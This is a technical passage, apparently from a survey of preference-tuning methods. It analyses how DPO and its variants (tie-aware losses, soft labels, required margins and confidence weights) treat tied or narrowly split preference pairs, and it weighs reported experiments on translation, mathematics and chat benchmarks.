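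| 2 | Davidson | 53% | 39% | 7% |

### From the models to the losses

Chen, Yang and colleagues turn these models into training methods by replacing the difference of scores with DPO's learned margin d. The loss is −ln P(A wins) when A is labelled the winner and −ln P(tie) when the pair is labelled a tie. They call the two methods DPO-RK and DPO-D.

When A wins, the DPO-RK loss is −ln σ(d − ln ν), which is the DPO loss with ln ν subtracted from the margin d. At the start of training with ν = 3, a labelled win pushes d up with a weight of 0.75, compared with 0.5 in DPO.

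The tie terms turn out to be simple. In the Rao-Kupper model,

P(tie) = (ν² − 1) × P(A wins) × P(B wins)

Taking logarithms, the loss on a tie equals the loss on one win for A plus the loss on one win for B, apart from a constant. In the Davidson model,

P(tie) = 2ν × √( P(A wins) × P(B wins) )

so a tie counts as half a win for each answer, as in chess. The slopes of the tie losses with respect to d are

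DPO-RK: P(A wins) − P(B wins)

DPO-D: ½ × [ P(A wins) − P(B wins) ]

Both weights are zero at d = 0. If training on other pairs has moved d to 2, the tie label pulls it back toward 0 with a weight of 0.67 under DPO-RK and 0.23 under DPO-D. If the dataset instead records the same tie as a win for A, plain DPO pushes d further up with a weight of 0.12.

A single tie label therefore has a finite target, d = 0, which plain DPO has only when opposite labels cancel.

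### What tie labels do to a slight majority

The section on measurement compared a divided population with a mostly indifferent one, both of which split 55 to 45 between gold and silver in a forced vote. The table gives the margin d that minimises the expected loss for each population.

| Method | 55% gold, 45% silver | 11% gold, 9% silver, 80% tie |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, ties left out | 0.20 | 0.20 |
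| DPO, each tie as half a vote for each answer | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| DPO-RK, ν = 3 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| DPO-D, ν = 1 | 0.40 | 0.08 |

For DPO-D at ν = 1, these values come from d = 2 ln((1 + g) / (1 − g)), where g is the share of judges who prefer gold minus the share who prefer silver.

Every method learns a margin that favours gold, but the margin must be large enough to overcome the reference policy's preference for silver. At β = 0.1, a margin of 0.20 overturns a lead of up to 7.4 to one. In the indifferent population, labelling the ties lowers that limit to about 2.2 to one with DPO-D and 1.6 to one with DPO-RK. The reference in the necklace example favours silver four to one, so gold overtakes silver only if the developer drops the ties instead of labelling them. That may be acceptable when 80% of people are indifferent, but tie labels do make it harder for a slightly preferred answer to win.

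The exact numbers depend on ν. Nobody in the divided population declares a tie, but both methods predict many, and this mismatch raises d to 0.40. If ν were about 4, DPO-D would predict ties from 80% of the judges in the other population, and its ideal margin there would return to 0.20. A single ν for the whole dataset can't fit both populations.

*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) analyses a related error in reward models, in which a model that doesn't match the judges' behaviour biases the measured strength of preferences, and proposes a correction. For example, if judges follow the Rao-Kupper formula with ν = 3, a Bradley-Terry fit again gets the sign of the difference between two answers' scores right but its size wrong. When the true difference is 0.2, the fit gives 0.30 if the developer drops the ties and 0.15 if the developer splits them evenly. When the true difference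 is 2, the estimates are 2.80 and 1.61.

### Labelled ties in translation and summarisation

Chen, Yang and colleagues tested the two losses on machine translation and summarization. Each tied pair consists of the two sampled answers with the closest automatic scores. The number of samples per prompt is eight in their conference slides but 32 in an earlier version of the paper. They trained models at several values of β and compared each model's output quality with how far it had moved from the reference model.

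Adding the tied pairs to plain DPO, with the higher-scoring answer labelled as the winner, lowered quality. In the translation runs, the learned margins on clear pairs grew much less than without the ties, and the margins on tied pairs hardly improved. The weights on the training steps also stayed high. When DPO trains on clear pairs alone, these weights shrink as the model fits the labels, but the labels on tied pairs are nearly arbitrary, so the model can learn little from them.

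Chen, Yang and colleagues found that the same pairs did no such damage when labelled as ties. Models trained with either tie-aware method produced translations and summaries about as good as those from DPO on clear pairs alone, but diverged less from the reference model.

In the published version, Chen, Yang and colleagues add two experiments and report that the tie-aware methods produce better output than DPO in both. One uses ALMA-R-Preference, a translation dataset, and counts two translations as tied when different quality measures rank them differently. The other uses GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. If all eight sampled solutions to a problem are correct, two of them, picked at random, form a tied pair. They attribute the improvement in mathematics to better preservation of correct answers.

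Two correct solutions tie because they are equally good for the task. Two translations can tie because quality measures disagree about them, since one may be more accurate and the other more fluent. That is closer to people disagreeing about which is better than to people having no preference. The loss treats both kinds of tie the same way.

It is also not obvious why ties should preserve correct answers. Labelled ties let a developer use problems that the model already solves every time, which provide no pair of a correct and an incorrect solution. But the tie loss depends only on the ratio of the two solutions' probabilities, so both could lose probability to a wrong solution without the loss increasing. The improvement may come from the model changing less overall, though the comparison doesn't isolate that effect.

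### Leaving a tie out does not leave it alone

Chen, Yang and colleagues checked whether training without ties leaves the ratios for tied pairs roughly unchanged. They computed learned margins for new Chinese-to-English translation pairs, some clear and some tied. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of d.

| Training | Clear pairs, β = 0.1 | Tied pairs, β = 0.1 | Tied pairs, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
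| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 | 0.4 ± 7.9 |
| DPO, ties entered as wins | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 | 0.2 ± 2.7 |
| DPO-RK, ties labelled | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 | 0.0 ± 1.7 |
| DPO-D, ties labelled | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 | 0.0 ± 2.4 |

The model trained without ties has by far the widest spread of preference probabilities on tied pairs. According to Chen, Yang and colleagues, it gave the vast majority of these pairs a probability close to 0 or 1. It had learned to separate good translations from bad ones by a wide margin, and it made equally strong distinctions between translations with nearly equal scores.

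For DPO on clear pairs, these margins mean that the log-ratio of two tied translations typically changes by 132 nats at β = 0.1 and 7.9 nats at β = 1. Even a change of 7.9 nats alters the ratio by a factor of about 2,700. DPO-RK reduces the typical change to 13 nats at β = 0.1 and 1.7 nats at β = 1. Labelling ties therefore keeps new tied pairs much closer to the reference, but at β = 0.1 their ratios can still change by a factor of several hundred thousand.

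These ties are not exact, since one translation in each pair scored slightly higher. Under DPO, the average margin favours that translation by 0.7 or less, while under the tie-aware methods it is almost exactly zero. An automatic score can't show whether such a small difference reflects a real preference or noise in the scoring. The tie labels were appropriate if it was noise, but they erased a slight preference if it was not.

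Chen, Yang and colleagues also sorted the same translation pairs into clear preferences and ties by applying the Rao-Kupper or the Davidson formula to the margins. The next table gives the share of each kind that they sorted correctly at β = 0.1.

| Training | Clear, Rao-Kupper | Tied, Rao-Kupper | Clear, Davidson | Tied, Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 87% | 33% | 84% | 46% |
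| DPO, ties entered as wins | 72% | 62% | 59% | 83% |
| Tie-aware loss that matches the formula | 75% | 72% | 80% | 68% |

The tie-aware methods have the best overall accuracy, 73% and 74%, but they recognise fewer clear preferences than DPO without ties. Their accuracy also falls as β rises, to 59% for DPO-RK and 63% for DPO-D at β = 1.

These figures make the finding about unseen ties look less extreme, at least at low β. If the sorting picks the most probable outcome, a pair counts as tied under the Davidson formula when its margin is between −1.39 and 1.39, or a preference probability between 20% and 80%. After DPO on clear pairs, 46% of the ties fell in that range at β = 0.1 and 23% at β = 1. The remaining ties, a majority at both values of β, acquired a strong preference in one direction.

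### What a tie label protects

Keeping the reference model's ratio on a tie helps only if that ratio was reasonable. Suppose a user asks for a story about a surgeon, and the reference model makes the surgeon a man nine times as often as a woman. Judges see one story of each kind and have no preference. Perfect training on that tie keeps the ratio at nine to one.

The tie label can even work against a correction. If other training data lowered the ratio to three to one, the story about a man would have a negative margin, and the tie loss would push that margin back towards zero. This would move the ratio back towards its original value, even though the judges said only that the two stories were equally good.

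Aiming for equal probabilities instead would fix this example but cause problems when one text is much longer than the other. A particular long story is normally far less probable than a particular short one, so forcing the two to be equally likely would make the model repeat the long one almost word for word. To correct the bias, a developer would have to balance how often the model writes each kind of story, which a comparison of two particular texts doesn't measure.

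The same caution applies to the lower divergence in the translation and summarisation experiments. Staying close to the reference model is an advantage when that model is already good at the task. It is less clearly an advantage on questions of opinion, where preference training may be meant to change the model's leanings.

### Ties from equal ratings

Guo and colleagues independently developed a method that is also based on Rao and Kupper's model. Their losses have the same form as those of DPO-RK, but they set the threshold to 0.5 instead of ln 3 (about 1.10). Under the model, two equally good answers then tie 24% of the time instead of 50%. They report that results change little for thresholds between 0.1 and 0.8.

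Guo and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B on sets of 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs. Ties, meaning pairs in which both answers had the same overall quality score, made up 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of each set. They report that their method predicted preferences more accurately than DPO on 1,500 new UltraFeedback pairs and on RewardBench.

However, the 1,500 pairs contained no ties, and a prediction counted as correct if the preferred answer's win was the most probable of the three outcomes. With a threshold of 0.5, a tie is never the most probable outcome. Even at d = 0, each answer has a 38% chance of winning, and a tie would become the most probable outcome only with a threshold above ln 2, about 0.69. The measure therefore reduces to reward accuracy. It can show that a model trained with ties still orders clear pairs correctly, but not that it recognises a tie.

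Guo and colleagues also report an advantage over DPO when the training data contain no ties. Part of the improvement must therefore come from the threshold in the loss for wins, which requires a wider margin on clear pairs, rather than from training on ties.

None of these training experiments used ties declared by people. Chen, Yang and colleagues used automatic scores and checks of correctness, and Guo and colleagues used GPT-4's ratings. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* names the lack of human-labelled ties as a limitation and attributes it to the cost of collecting them. Guo and colleagues did find many such ties in public chat arenas, where people compare the replies of two models. As the section on measurement showed, two answers can share a rating merely because the scale is coarse, so an equal rating is weak evidence that people would have no preference.

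### Testing reward models on equally good answers

A reward model can also score equally good answers differently, and RLHF then trains the policy on that difference. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, tests for this with a set of prompts called "Ties". Each of these prompts has several correct answers as well as incorrect ones, whereas most of the benchmark requires the model to pick the one correct answer out of four.

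The score on this set combines two requirements. Every correct answer must score higher than every incorrect one, and the gap between correct and incorrect answers must be larger than the gap between the best-scoring and worst-scoring correct answers. Suppose the prompt asks for a month with 31 days and two reward models give these invented scores:

| Answer | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|
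| January | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| March | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| July | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| April (incorrect) | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Both models rank all the correct answers above April. In model 1, the correct answers differ by at most 0.4, and the lowest of them is 3.6 above April. Model 2 fails the second requirement because it scores January 7 points above July, but July only 1 point above April. Training a policy on these scores would favor January over July much more strongly than July over April.

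A reward model that passes can still produce a policy that favours one correct answer over another. With β = 0.1 and a reference that gives January and July equal probability, model 1's gap of 0.4 leads perfect RLHF to make January 55 times as probable as July. The benchmark compares the two gaps, but the policy's ratio depends on the gap between the correct answers divided by β. A developer who wants variety would have to check that quantity too, or remove small score differences before training the policy.

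## Should close pairs be dropped, down-weighted or trained differently?

Few preference datasets contain tie labels, but many contain ratings, vote counts or a model's confidence, which developers can use to find the close pairs. Some developers drop those pairs. Others keep them but give them less weight, change the target margin in the loss, or switch to a loss that doesn't use the rejected answer.

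### Five remedies for a 55:45 pair

Suppose a developer correctly estimates that 55% of judges prefer gold to silver. The table gives the loss that each remedy applies to a label for gold, and the learned margin d that minimizes the total loss. In the "one label" column, the dataset stores a single label, for gold. In the "all labels" column, it stores 55 labels for gold and 45 for silver, and the developer applies the remedy to each.

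| Remedy | Loss on a label for gold | Ideal d, one label | Ideal d, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain DPO) | −ln σ(d) | infinite | 0.20 |
| Drop the pair | 0 | no target | no target |
| Weight by confidence | −0.10 ln σ(d) | infinite | 0.20 |
| Soft label | −0.55 ln σ(d) − 0.45 ln σ(−d) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Required margin of 0.20 | −ln σ(d − 0.20) | infinite | 0.22 |
| Supervised loss | −ln π(gold) / T | infinite | 0.16 |

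T is the number of tokens in the answer. The supervised loss doesn't contain d, so the last row assumes β = 0.1, two answers of equal length, and the earlier reference policy, which favours silver four to one.

With one label per pair, only the soft label has a finite target. The confidence weight looks similar at first. If q is the estimated share for gold, the weight is 2q − 1, and the upward pushes on d are

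soft label: q − σ(d)

confidence weight: (2q − 1) × σ(−d)

At d = 0, the upward push on d is q − 1/2, or 0.05, for both the soft label and the weighted label, compared with 0.5 for plain DPO. At d = 0.20, the soft label's push reaches zero, while the weighted label's is still 0.045. At d = 2, the soft label pushes d back down with a strength of 0.33, while the weighted label still pushes it up with a strength of 0.01. Weighting a single label therefore resembles using a soft label only early in training.

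At the start of training, the push on the close pair is 0.55 with a required margin and 0.50 without one. The method favours clear pairs only by giving them larger margins. A clear pair with a required margin of 2 gets a starting push of 0.88. Since no push can exceed 1, a required margin can't give a clear pair even twice the weight of a close one at the start, whereas confidence weights can differ by a factor of ten or more.

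Soft labels can backfire if the dataset already contains the minority's labels, because the loss then counts the disagreement twice. The resulting target margin is 0.02, but gold overtakes silver only when the margin reaches 0.14.

### Dropping close pairs

*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) gives the usual case for filtering, which is that near-tied pairs lower the signal-to-noise ratio and produce gradients that pull the policy in incompatible directions. This objection is fair when the dataset has one label per pair, since a label on a 55:45 pair is wrong 45% of the time. If the dataset contains every judge's label, however, the opposing gradients stop d at 0.20, and removing the conflict would remove the information about how close the pair is.

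Filtering can also remove good answers. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes that DPO has no direct signal to raise the probability of high-quality answers that are missing from the comparisons, and recommends keeping high-quality answers well represented as well as looking for clear preferences. Suppose four answers to a prompt have ratings of 9, 8.8, 5 and 2. If the dataset compares every pair, a filter that drops gaps below one point removes only the comparison between the two best answers, and both still appear in other pairs. If the dataset has only one pair per prompt, and that pair is the top two, the filter removes both answers.

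The experiments suggest that DPO learns little that is useful from close pairs alone. In the experiment with three groups of 5,000 pairs described earlier, Pang and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B's win rate fell as the rating gaps narrowed. They also trained on 2,000 pairs whose answers had equal ratings, so the ratings gave no basis for the label. Llama's win rate fell from 10.2% before preference training to 6.3% with highly rated pairs and 7.6% with low-rated ones. Mistral-7B's rose slightly, from 1.2% to 2.4% and 1.9% respectively.

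That doesn't mean dropping such pairs from a larger dataset helps. Pang and colleagues compared plain DPO with their own method, MixDPO, and with SelectiveDPO, a 2025 method that drops the pairs with the highest validation loss. The table shows win rates against GPT-4-Turbo on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2, as judged by GPT-4.1. The first figure in each cell is adjusted for answer length, because judges tend to favour long answers.

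| Model and data | DPO | SelectiveDPO | MixDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, UltraFeedback | 9.4% / 16.8% | 8.9% / 30.4% | 14.4% / 36.7% |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 5.1% / 4.7% | 3.9% / 5.5% | 7.7% / 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, UltraFeedback | 2.4% / 3.6% | 3.1% / 5.6% | 3.5% / 5.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, Argilla | 2.9% / 12.2% | 3.6% / 5.2% | 9.2% / 20.6% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, re-rated data | 19.5% / 20.3% | 3.3% / 1.1% | 29.5% / 25.6% |

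SelectiveDPO raised the unadjusted win rate in three of the five settings and lowered it in the other two. In one of those two, the win rate fell from 20.3% to 1.1%, a drop so large that it probably reflects a failed training run more than the effect of filtering. SelectiveDPO also sorts the pairs from easy to hard, so we can't tell how much of its gains came from dropping pairs.

### Supervised training on the closest pairs

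MixDPO keeps the close pairs but uses them only to train the model to imitate the preferred answers, ignoring the rejected ones. Pang and colleagues sort UltraFeedback from the widest rating gap to the narrowest and run DPO on roughly 54,000 pairs. They then switch to imitation for the 7,387 pairs with a gap below half a point.

In their cleanest test, every model went through the same DPO stage, then either continued with DPO on the close pairs, stopped, or switched to supervised training. Supervised training clearly improved the length-adjusted win rate compared with stopping, without lowering the unadjusted rate much.

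This benefit depends on sending only a few pairs to supervised training. When Pang and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.5 to 1 point, Llama's length-adjusted win rate fell from 14.4% to 6.5%. At 1.5 points, which sends about half the dataset to supervised training, its unadjusted win rate was 2.6%, well below the starting model's 10.2%. On Arena-Hard, another set of prompts with an AI judge, Llama scored 16.6% with MixDPO even at the best threshold, compared with 20.4% with plain DPO.

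These results don't show that the model learned which of two close answers people prefer, because the supervised loss depends only on the preferred answer. Two answers with nearly equal ratings may be about equally good to imitate, so training on the rejected answers from the same 7,387 pairs would be a useful control.

Pang and colleagues attribute the harm to likelihood displacement between similar answers, but this explanation is also uncertain. When they measured similarity with an embedding model, pairs with close ratings tended to be less similar, which they put down to the model's limits. Filtering out the pairs with the highest CHES scores, which had predicted displacement in earlier experiments, lowered Llama's length-adjusted win rate from 9.4% to 8.1% when they kept 90% of the pairs, and to 6.2% when they kept half.

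Sorting the pairs may itself reduce the weight of the close ones. MixDPO's default learning rate follows a cosine curve that falls towards zero. If that curve spans a single sorted pass through UltraFeedback, the model sees the closest 12% of pairs last, when the rate is below 4% of its peak. The order of training examples doesn't change the minimum of the loss, so it wouldn't matter in the ideal case, but in a single pass it can affect how much the model learns from each pair.

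### Soft labels

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, turn a rating gap into a soft label:

q = σ(scale × rating gap)

The ideal learned margin is therefore the scale times the gap. In their example, a gap of nine points gives a target of about 95% and a gap of three points gives 70%. They chose the scale by validation accuracy, not by counting votes, so a target of 70% doesn't mean that 70% of people would agree.

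Gemma models were trained on UltraFeedback and on SHP, a dataset built from Reddit users' votes, with pairs sampled evenly across score differences. The table gives their MT-Bench scores, which GPT-4 assigned on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Data and model | Before | DPO | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, 2B | 4.73 | 6.09 | 6.10 |
| UltraFeedback, 7B | 6.84 | 7.40 | 7.53 |
| SHP, 2B | 4.73 | 5.13 | 5.57 |
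| SHP, 7B | 6.84 | 6.49 | 7.23 |

Soft labels made little difference on UltraFeedback but helped considerably on SHP, where plain DPO made the larger model worse. Kim and colleagues suggest that human preferences are noisier than AI ratings, so the strength of each preference matters more. But soft labels also give training a finite target, which plain DPO lacks, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from that. Training a third model with the same soft label on every pair would separate the two effects.

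*VPO* (2024) starts from vote counts and uses a Bayesian estimate of the preference share, which pulls small samples towards an even split. With a uniform prior, k votes for A out of n give

q = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

Adding one vote to each side before computing the target avoids treating a single vote as if the whole population agreed. A single vote then gives a target of 67% and an ideal learned margin of 0.69. Three unanimous votes give 80% and 1.39, and 55 votes out of 100 give 54.9% and 0.20. But if every pair has only one vote, every pair still gets the same target.

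*VPO* applies the same estimate to IPO. In standard IPO, the target shift is the same for every labelled pair, 1/(2β) in *VPO*'s notation. With the estimate, the target grows in proportion to the strength of the preference, so the necklace pair's target would be about a tenth of the maximum.

### Required margins

Chittepu and colleagues use judgments of which of two preferences is stronger to set a required margin for each pair. If gold over silver is stronger than tea over coffee, the loss is

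−ln σ(d(gold over silver) − d(tea over coffee))

The loss treats the weaker preference's margin as a fixed number between 0 and 10, so training on this comparison changes only the stronger preference. If training could also change the weaker one, the policy could lower the loss by reversing its preference between tea and coffee.

The method of choosing comparisons determines how much close pairs count. Each comparison matches two preferences and trains the policy only on the stronger one. With random pairing and twice as many comparisons as preferences, each preference appears in four comparisons on average. A preference stronger than 90% of the others trains the policy about 3.6 times, and one stronger than only 10% trains it about 0.4 times, so random pairing gives close pairs less weight. Balanced pairing instead matches every preference with two weaker ones, so close pairs count as much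 as clear ones.

The main experiment trained Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback, with strength judgments derived from the dataset's ratings. The figures are averages over six runs. The win rates against DPO are based on judgments by UltraRM, a reward model that agreed with GPT-4.1-mini 69% of the time on a sample of 512 prompts.

| Method | Reward accuracy | Win rate against DPO | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted |
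|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2% | – | 11.7% |
| Required margin of 1 for every pair | 71.2% | 54.9% | 11.7% |
| Required margin equal to the rating gap | 71.9% | 61.3% | 12.4% |
| Loss weighted by the rating gap | 72.1% | 53.7% | 11.0% |
| Compared preferences, balanced pairing | 80.0% | 57.8% | 12.3% |
| Compared preferences, random pairing | 71.1% | 62.4% | 14.2% |

Of these researchers, only Chittepu and colleagues report test accuracy by size of rating gap. The model trained with balanced pairing was more accurate than the others on pairs with small gaps and less accurate on pairs with large ones. Its overall accuracy was higher because small gaps are common. However, UltraRM gave higher scores to the answers from the model trained with random pairing, which neglects close pairs.

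They suspect that balanced pairing overfits to weak, noisy preferences. They also derive a bound on the error of a linear reward model, which they offer only as intuition. The bound grows with the sum of 1/(required margin)², so one pair with a required margin of 0.1 adds as much to the sum as a hundred pairs with a margin of 1.

One of their tests casts doubt on whether better knowledge of preference strength produced the gain in accuracy. They flipped up to half of the strength judgments at random. With half flipped, the judgments contained no information about which preference was stronger, yet the balanced-pairing model's accuracy rose slightly. Its win rates fell, so strength information seems to matter more for the model's answers than for its accuracy.

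The method also worked when GPT-4.1-mini judged the strength of 5,000 preferences. Random pairing won 62.2% of comparisons against DPO, while required margins based on ratings won 56.9%. Random pairing's reward accuracy was about the same as DPO's.

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, introduce γ-PO, which sets the required margin from the policy's own learned margin. It requires a wider margin when the policy already separates two answers widely and a narrower one when the policy barely separates them. They show that this approximates a soft label that moves closer to 50% as the learned margin shrinks. Because the learned margin reflects how ambiguous a pair is to the policy, γ-PO also lowers the required margin on pairs where people agree but the policy hasn't yet learned to separate the answers.

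In one study, adding dynamic margins to DPO raised the average of three AI-judged win rates for all four models tested, by 1.1 to 6.2 points. Using the same soft label for every pair changed that average by −0.2 to +4.7 points, so part of the gain probably doesn't depend on knowing which pairs are close. The training data probably contained few close pairs, because the researchers generated five answers to each prompt, scored them with a reward model, and kept only the best and worst.

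With 10% of the labels flipped at random, dynamic margins raised Mistral's average from 24.9% with SimPO to 26.3%, and a constant soft label raised it to 25.9%. Random flips affect clear and close pairs alike, whereas real disagreement is concentrated on close pairs.

### Confidence weights

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, use a small model to label pairs for a larger one. They train the small model, with 125 million or 500 million parameters, on 30% of the human labels. It then labels the remaining pairs, and each pair's loss gets the weight

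2 × σ(difference in the small model's scores) − 1

A pair gets a weight of 0.10 if the small model gives one answer a 55% chance of being preferred, and 0.50 if the chance is 75%. The alternative tested was keeping only the 30% or 40% of pairs on which the small model was most confident. Each method's result is the share of prompts on which a separate reward model scored the model's answer higher after preference training than before.

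| Large model and data | Top 30% | Top 40% | All pairs, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, harmlessness | 72.3% | 70.5% | 72.9% |
| OPT-1.3B, helpfulness | 70.1% | 66.3% | 72.7% |
| OPT-1.3B, both | 67.7% | 68.2% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harmlessness | 70.6% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, helpfulness | 58.7% | 60.2% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, both | 71.3% | 70.4% | 75.2% |

Weighting did better in every row, beating the top 30% by 3.8 points on average. Without the Qwen helpfulness result, the average gap is 2.1 points. Each figure comes from one training run, so the consistent direction is more convincing than the size of any single gap.

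Weighting pairs by σ(score difference) worked less well, averaging 69.4% with Qwen against 72.7% for the formula above. It gives a pair with equal scores half as much weight as one with a very large score difference. The result suggests that pairs the small model scores about equally should get almost no weight, at least when the small model also supplies their labels.

Afzali and colleagues also report that Qwen2.5-7B scored an average of 5.5 points higher with these weighted labels than with human labels on the whole dataset. This is surprising, since the small models' labels matched the human labels only 63% to 69% of the time. One possible reason is that a small model is trained on many people's votes, so its label for a close pair can be nearer to the majority's preference than one person's label is. Another is that the human labels all had full weight, however close the pair.

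*Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (2024) weights pairs without a second model. The model solves a reasoning problem many times, the most common final answer becomes the preferred one, and the pair's weight depends on the margin in votes. If 11 of 20 solutions reach one answer and 9 reach another, the weight is 2/20, or 0.10, the same as above. But one of those answers may be correct regardless of the vote. A narrow margin shows that the model is unsure, not that people would be divided, so down-weighting the pair doesn't discard anyone's slight preference.

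Filtering by votes helped up to a point. Raising the minimum vote share from 10% to 70% widened the accuracy gap between chosen and rejected solutions from 18 to 68 percentage points. The trained model's performance improved by 1.92% as the minimum rose from 10% to 50%, because the gain in the pairs' quality outweighed the loss of data.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) presents a newer method that estimates the weights and the preferences together in repeated passes. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, the errors in both shrink towards zero as the data grow, provided the first estimate already points in nearly the right direction. In its experiments on language models, the method down-weights unreliable comparisons without reversing their labels.

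### Do close pairs harm or teach?

Most of this work treats close pairs as a source of noise. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) instead selects pairs for their difficulty, which it measures by the learned margin. The rationale is that the model still has something to learn from pairs with small or negative learned margins, which get the largest weights in DPO's gradient.

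The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they use different margins. When the data contain every judge's label, the average push on a pair is p − σ(d), which depends on both the preference share and the learned margin:

| Judges who prefer A | Learned margin 0.1 | Learned margin 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | +0.43 | 0.00 |
| 55% | +0.03 | −0.40 |

When the model barely prefers A, the pair is worth training on if 95% of people prefer A, but the model is already nearly right if only 55% do. The 55% pair becomes informative when the model is far too confident in A, because training on its labels should then reduce the margin. A filter that selects pairs with small learned margins would miss that pair, and so would one that drops pairs on which people are divided.

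With only one label per pair, a developer who selects pairs with small learned margins can't tell the two pairs in the left-hand column apart. One shows a preference the model hasn't learned, while the other's label is nearly random. Rating gaps don't solve this, for the reasons given in the section on measurement.

The choice of margin may also affect results. Pang and colleagues ran MixDPO with three definitions of a difficult pair. Llama's length-adjusted win rate was 14.4% with rating gaps, 8.8% with distance between embeddings, and 7.1% with gaps between reward scores. Plain DPO scored 9.4%, so only the version with rating gaps beat it on this measure. But the other two versions used a learning rate one tenth as high, so the difference may not come from the choice of margin alone.

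Most of the evidence also doesn't address whether the slightly preferred answer comes out ahead. Kim, Sun, Pang and their colleagues rely mainly on scores or win rates from AI judges, and Afzali and colleagues use a reward model. Pang and colleagues report reward accuracy for each of their three groups, but they trained a separate model for each group. Even the breakdown by Chittepu and colleagues is based on gaps between AI ratings and tests only the sign of d, so it doesn't show which answer was more probable or what a divided population prefers.

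### Which remedies can reverse a slight preference?

We again assume that the data contain every judge's label and that training finds the minimum of the loss. If the policy can fit each pair separately, multiplying a pair's whole loss by a positive weight doesn't change where that loss is lowest, so confidence weighting leaves the ideal margin at m. Replacing the individual labels with a soft label q gives d = ln(q / (1 − q)), and d has the right sign whenever q is on the correct side of one half. For the necklace pair, an error of just over five percentage points in q is enough to reverse that sign.

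With a required margin γ, the model still learns to prefer the majority's answer if the margin is the same for labels that favour A and labels that favour B. At d = 0, the push towards A is pσ(γ) and the push towards B is (1 − p)σ(γ), so the larger push is always towards the answer with more labels.

The sign of the ideal margin can change if the weight or required margin varies with each judge's strength of feeling. Suppose the 55 judges who prefer gold find it slightly better and their labels get a weight of 1, while the 45 who prefer silver find it much better and their labels get a weight of 2. The ideal margin is then ln(55/90), or −0.49, which favours silver. Requiring a margin of 0 for labels that prefer gold and 0.5 for labels that prefer silver would also reverse the sign, but only barely. A developer may want this if strong feelings should outweigh a larger number of mild ones,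 but training then no longer recovers the majority's preference.

Weights that depend on the model's current ranking of the answers are riskier. Suppose a label gets a weight of 1 if it matches that ranking and 0.5 if it doesn't. If the model starts out ranking silver higher, the 55 labels for gold count as only 27.5 against silver's 45, and training continues to favour silver. If it starts out ranking gold higher, gold wins by 55 to 22.5, so the result depends on the starting point. γ-PO's margins also depend on the model's current ranking, but Sun and colleagues find that they stay within a limited range, which makes such a reversal less likely.

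Supervised training matches the proportions in the labels, so if the answers are equally long, gold gets 55% and silver 45%. But MixDPO divides each answer's loss by its length, so an answer's ideal probability is proportional to its share of the labels divided by its length (p/T). If the gold answer has 50 tokens and the silver one 40, gold gets just over 49%. With a 55/45 split, a preference for the longer answer reverses once that answer is more than about 22% longer.

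If a close pair is dropped, its margin has to be inferred from the other comparisons. This can work well if the Bradley-Terry model holds. For example, if comparisons with a third answer C put A 1.2 ahead of C and B 1.0 ahead of C, the model can infer that A leads B by 0.20. If no single set of scores fits the judges' preferences, dropping the close pair can reverse the fitted order. In the earlier three-answer example, 52.5% of judges prefer A to B, but B does better than A against C, so a model fitted without the A-B comparisons would rank B higher. The table shows the fitted lead of A over B when all three pairs start with the same number of judgments.

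| Treatment of the pairs | Fitted lead of A over B | Ratio of B to A at β = 0.1, even reference |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | −0.08 | 2.2 to one |
| Confidence weights, 2p − 1 | −0.34 | about 30 to one |
| Drop the comparison of A and B | −0.50 | about 150 to one |

Equal weighting already ranks the wrong answer slightly ahead. Confidence weighting makes the error worse because it gives the comparison of A and B, the only direct evidence that people prefer A, a weight of only 0.05, compared with 0.46 for B and C.
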